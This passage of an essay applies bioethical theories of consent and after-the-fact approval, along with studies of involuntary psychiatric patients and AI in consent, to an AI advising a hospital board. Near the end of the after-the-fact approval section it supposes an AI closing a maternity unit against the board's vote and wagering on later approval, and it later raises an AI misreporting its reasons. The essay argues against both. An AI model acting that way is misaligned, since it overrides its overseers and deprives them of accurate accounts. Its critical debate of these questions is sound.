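Some philosophers think this doctrine demands the wrong kind of explanation. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that fully explicit disclosure is impossible, because a doctor can always describe an operation in more detail. They also argue that consent to a treatment under one description does not extend to everything else that is true of it. For example, a patient can agree to a biopsy without agreeing to everything it turns out to involve.

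Manson and O'Neill instead treat consent as a waiver. Surgeons normally may not cut people, but a patient who consents to an operation lifts that prohibition for a particular surgeon and purpose. The patient needs an honest and relevant account of what they are permitting, and should be able to ask for more information or withdraw. They don't need to know everything about the surgery. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* similarly describes consent as a way for competent adults to permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights, provided they understand what they are authorising.

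On this view, giving permission takes much less understanding than checking whether a decision is correct. A board could let an AI spend up to £50,000 a month on extra night staff by waiving its rule that members approve all spending. To do this responsibly, members would need to know the limit and how to revoke the permission, but they wouldn't have to follow the AI's calculations.

Manson and O'Neill require doctors to communicate honestly and in a way that suits the patient, so waivers don't necessarily let them say too little. Montgomery knew that she was agreeing to a vaginal birth, which might be enough for valid consent under a very lenient version of the theory. But a doctor honestly answering a woman who fears her baby is too big would surely mention that its shoulders might get stuck.

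Other critics complain that consent has become little more than a signature. The UK Supreme Court shared this concern, saying that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely asking for a signature on a form. A hospital may still value the form as protection against lawsuits, just as a health service might value a record that the board received a 400-page explanation and voted yes.

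### Approval given afterwards

Doctors sometimes treat people who refuse. According to MDedge's summary of his "thank you" theory, the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed in 1975 that compulsory hospital treatment can be justified by showing that the patient is grateful after recovering. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had suggested something similar about children in 1972, when he described parents who restrict a child as wagering that the child will later see the restriction was wise.

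Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, re-interviewed 60 patients as they left a state hospital. Nearly two-thirds were involuntary patients who had doubted the value of being there, and 15 of these (about 40%) now thought it had helped. According to *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), this sample probably included too many patients with good outcomes. In the larger study that paper reports, researchers interviewed 433 patients at two American hospitals and re-interviewed 270 of them some weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed it changed their minds.

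The patients showed little sign of gratitude, however. They later reported as much coercion as they had at admission, and felt no more positive about being admitted. Among patients who had at first denied needing hospital treatment, 44% of those who had felt coerced later said they had needed it, compared with 72% of those who had not.

Researchers have since asked involuntary patients in other countries. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers ten European countries, and *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* covers two South African hospitals. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, cites results from England.

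| Place | When researchers asked | Patients who thought the admission right or necessary |
|---|---|---|
| KwaZulu-Natal | At discharge | About 67% |
| Ten European countries | After three months | 62.6% |
| England | After one year | 40% |

These figures include patients who had agreed with their admission from the start. Nearly a third of involuntary patients in the Norwegian study said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. If 30% of the European patients had agreed at first and still did, only about 47% of the others came to agree. Researchers also lost touch with many patients, and a third of those in the European study gave no opinion at three months.

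Gratitude was again less common than agreement. In KwaZulu-Natal, only just over a third of patients were pleased to have been admitted. In research cited by *Coercion in psychiatric care*, 51% of committed patients said they had been violated as a person during their care.

Even sincere approval may not show that the treatment helped. The patient may have recovered, or may only have come to see things as the hospital does. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* reports that when physicians would disagree about whether to detain someone, detention leaves the person worse off. This result covers only borderline cases, but it suggests some patients could approve of a detention that harmed them.

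*Patients' Revisions* quotes the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who concludes only that if enough patients later approve, doctors may have been right not to give too much weight to their earlier refusals. The refusals still count for something, and the doctors still coerced their patients.

*A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) defends the stronger view that consent given afterwards can make an act permissible. Chwang takes consent to mean not minding the act and giving up any claim to compensation, which people can do after the act as well as before it. This is different from gratitude. Someone who misses a plane that explodes because a gang knocked them out may be glad about what happened and still demand compensation. One objection is that a brainwasher could produce the attitude that Chwang describes. He replies that brainwashing also invalidates consent given in advance. People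 may also change their minds repeatedly after an act, but they can do that before an act too.

A harder objection is that a man might force sex on a woman because he expects her not to mind later. Chwang replies that refusal carries special weight in sexual matters and may outweigh consent given at another time. That is plausible, but forced medication also overrides a person's control of their own body, so the same reasoning seems to count against the "thank you" theory.

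An AI that closed the maternity unit against the board's vote could make Dworkin's wager. In the American study, that wager would have failed for nearly half of the patients who at first denied needing treatment. The AI would also lack the excuse that doctors have when a patient is unconscious, because it could have explained the closure and accepted the board's answer.

### AI in the consent process

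AI systems have begun to help doctors obtain consent. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies. Five tested AI in the consent process itself, while the rest examined AI-written consent documents or AI answers to patients' questions.

In a Turkish trial, patients who could question GPT-3 understood the risks of a heart examination better than those who heard only from a physician. In a Canadian trial, men who used ChatGPT before discussing a vasectomy had shorter consultations, and their doctors thought they understood the procedure better. The doctors' impressions are weaker evidence than a test of the patients would have been. In a Chinese trial, knee-replacement patients were less anxious when ChatGPT took part. Lower anxiety may be a benefit but does not show better consent. Montgomery's obstetrician decided against a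 further scan partly because the scans were making Montgomery anxious.

The review also found problems. In one study, GPT-4 fabricated 37% of the references it supplied, and in another, 1.3% of ChatGPT's answers about spinal surgery contained serious medical errors. Dababneh and colleagues searched for studies in February 2025, so these models are now old, and current ones may well make fewer of these mistakes. But AI-written leaflets about painkillers also used more positive language than traditional leaflets did, and greater ability would not necessarily correct that slant.

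Simpler language can also make an explanation worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a Korean study in which AI editing made information about liver surgery easier to read, but reviewers rated its descriptions of risk lower. None of the document studies in that review showed that patients understood more. Many researchers have experts rate the text instead of testing patients. For example, Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, asked three surgeons to assess what four chatbots wrote about six cancer operations.

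Chatbots fit one of Manson and O'Neill's recommendations because patients can ask them for as much detail as they want. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* reports that users of an early rule-based chatbot liked being able to control the pace and depth of the conversation.

In all these studies, however, doctors already knew what a good explanation should contain. The results therefore show how well AI can pass on medical knowledge that people have, but not whether it can explain a decision that only the AI can assess.

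### How far the precedent reaches

Consent authorises a treatment but does not make it the right one. In *Montgomery*, Lady Hale wrote that a woman may choose a vaginal birth and accept its risks whatever doctors think, but cannot force a doctor to provide treatment that the doctor considers futile. A professional therefore judges whether a treatment is acceptable, and the patient separately decides whether to have it. The endorsement criterion relies on one verdict for both purposes. If no human can assess an AI's decision, nobody can make the professional's judgement.

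Consent also covers only the patient's own treatment. A woman can accept or refuse a caesarean, but she can't consent to closing the maternity unit on behalf of the other women who might use it. The UK Supreme Court observed that medical care depends on decisions about resources and hospital administration, which people can in principle challenge under public law. Closing the unit is such a decision, so the board needs public authority for it as well as an explanation.

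Patients can rely on a doctor's explanation partly because of the institutions around it. Some of these have rough counterparts for AI.

| Safeguard in medicine | Nearest counterpart for an AI explainer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Testing before release, or approval for a specific medical use | The tests may not cover an unusual closure |
| Second opinion | A different AI model or a human expert | Models may share mistakes, and the expert may be unable to follow the reasons |
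| Liability | A claim against the developer or the health service | A court may be unable to find out why the AI left something out |
| Right to refuse | A binding vote by the board | A woman who loses the unit has no refusal of her own |

Liability may carry over best to AI. Montgomery sued the health board rather than her obstetrician, and she could have done the same if an AI had advised her. But her case relied heavily on the obstetrician's testimony that she had kept quiet because women would otherwise ask for a caesarean. An AI might give an inaccurate account of its reasons, so a court would need records of what it told other patients and tests of what it says when the facts change.

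The right to refuse is harder to reproduce. A patient can refuse treatment without giving a reason, and the doctor must usually accept that. A board can have the same power over an AI if nothing happens until the board votes and the AI cannot carry out the plan by other means, but the women in the village would still depend on the board to refuse for them.
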